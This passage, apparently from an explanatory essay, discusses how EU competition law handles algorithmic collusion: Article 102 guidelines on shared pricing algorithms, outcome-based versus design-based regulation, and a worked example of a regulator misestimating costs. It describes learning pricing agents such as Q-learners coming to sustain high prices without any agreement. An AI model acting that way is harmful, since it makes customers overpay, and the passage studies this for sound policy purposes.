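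Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices between firms, so it leaves much the same gap for independent learning. Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, which several firms can hold collectively. On 3 September 2026, the European Commission adopted guidelines under which shared pricing algorithms can support a finding of collective dominance, according to *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), an article by The Culled Criterion, an AI-assisted newsroom. That would let the Commission act without proving an agreement. However, the guidelines deal with abuses that shut out competitors, whereas learned collusion harms customers by making them pay too much.

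### Regulating prices or regulating programs

One way to close the gap would be to drop the requirement of an agreement and judge markets by their results. This rule would cover high prices whatever sustains them, including mechanisms researchers have not yet discovered, and would not penalize the fishers as long as fish buyers were better off.

Nobody observes the competitive price, so a regulator has to estimate it from costs and demand, and small mistakes matter. Suppose a regulator believes that each unit costs the sellers 1 when it really costs 1.3. Two sellers competing as hard as they can would then charge about 1.74. Using its benchmarks of 1.473 and 1.925, the regulator would calculate a collusion index of 0.58, not far below the 0.67 that trained Q-learners reach. A firm also could not know beforehand which price was legal, and the rule could turn into general price control.

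Auditors could avoid part of this problem by checking a seller's own records to see whether it passed up more profitable prices, since prices can't stay above the competitive level for long if every seller keeps its calibrated regret low. The check still requires an estimate of demand, and Sivachandran and Paleja point out that such audits find collusion only after it has happened.

Design rules apply before anyone has overpaid. A firm can check its own compliance, and an inspector can read code or ask what data a program receives. These rules suit shared software best, because one vendor's program affects many sellers and there are documents to inspect. The case for design rules is much weaker with independent learners. No known list of forbidden features would catch every program that can learn to charge high prices, and agents need several of the obvious candidates, such as memory, patience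 and reacting to others, to share a resource such as a lake. Design rules meant for pricing software would therefore have to be limited to it rather than extended to learning agents in general.

The most workable approach is probably to use market results to decide which markets to investigate, and to choose the remedy separately. In *Regulating Collusion*, Chassang and Ortner (2022) include measures to contain collusion that authorities can't deal with more directly, and they insist that regulation work with courts as they currently operate. High margins alone would seldom convince a court that two firms had conspired, but they could be enough to justify a different auction format or a prominence rule, which a regulator or platform can introduce without proving how any firm's program works.
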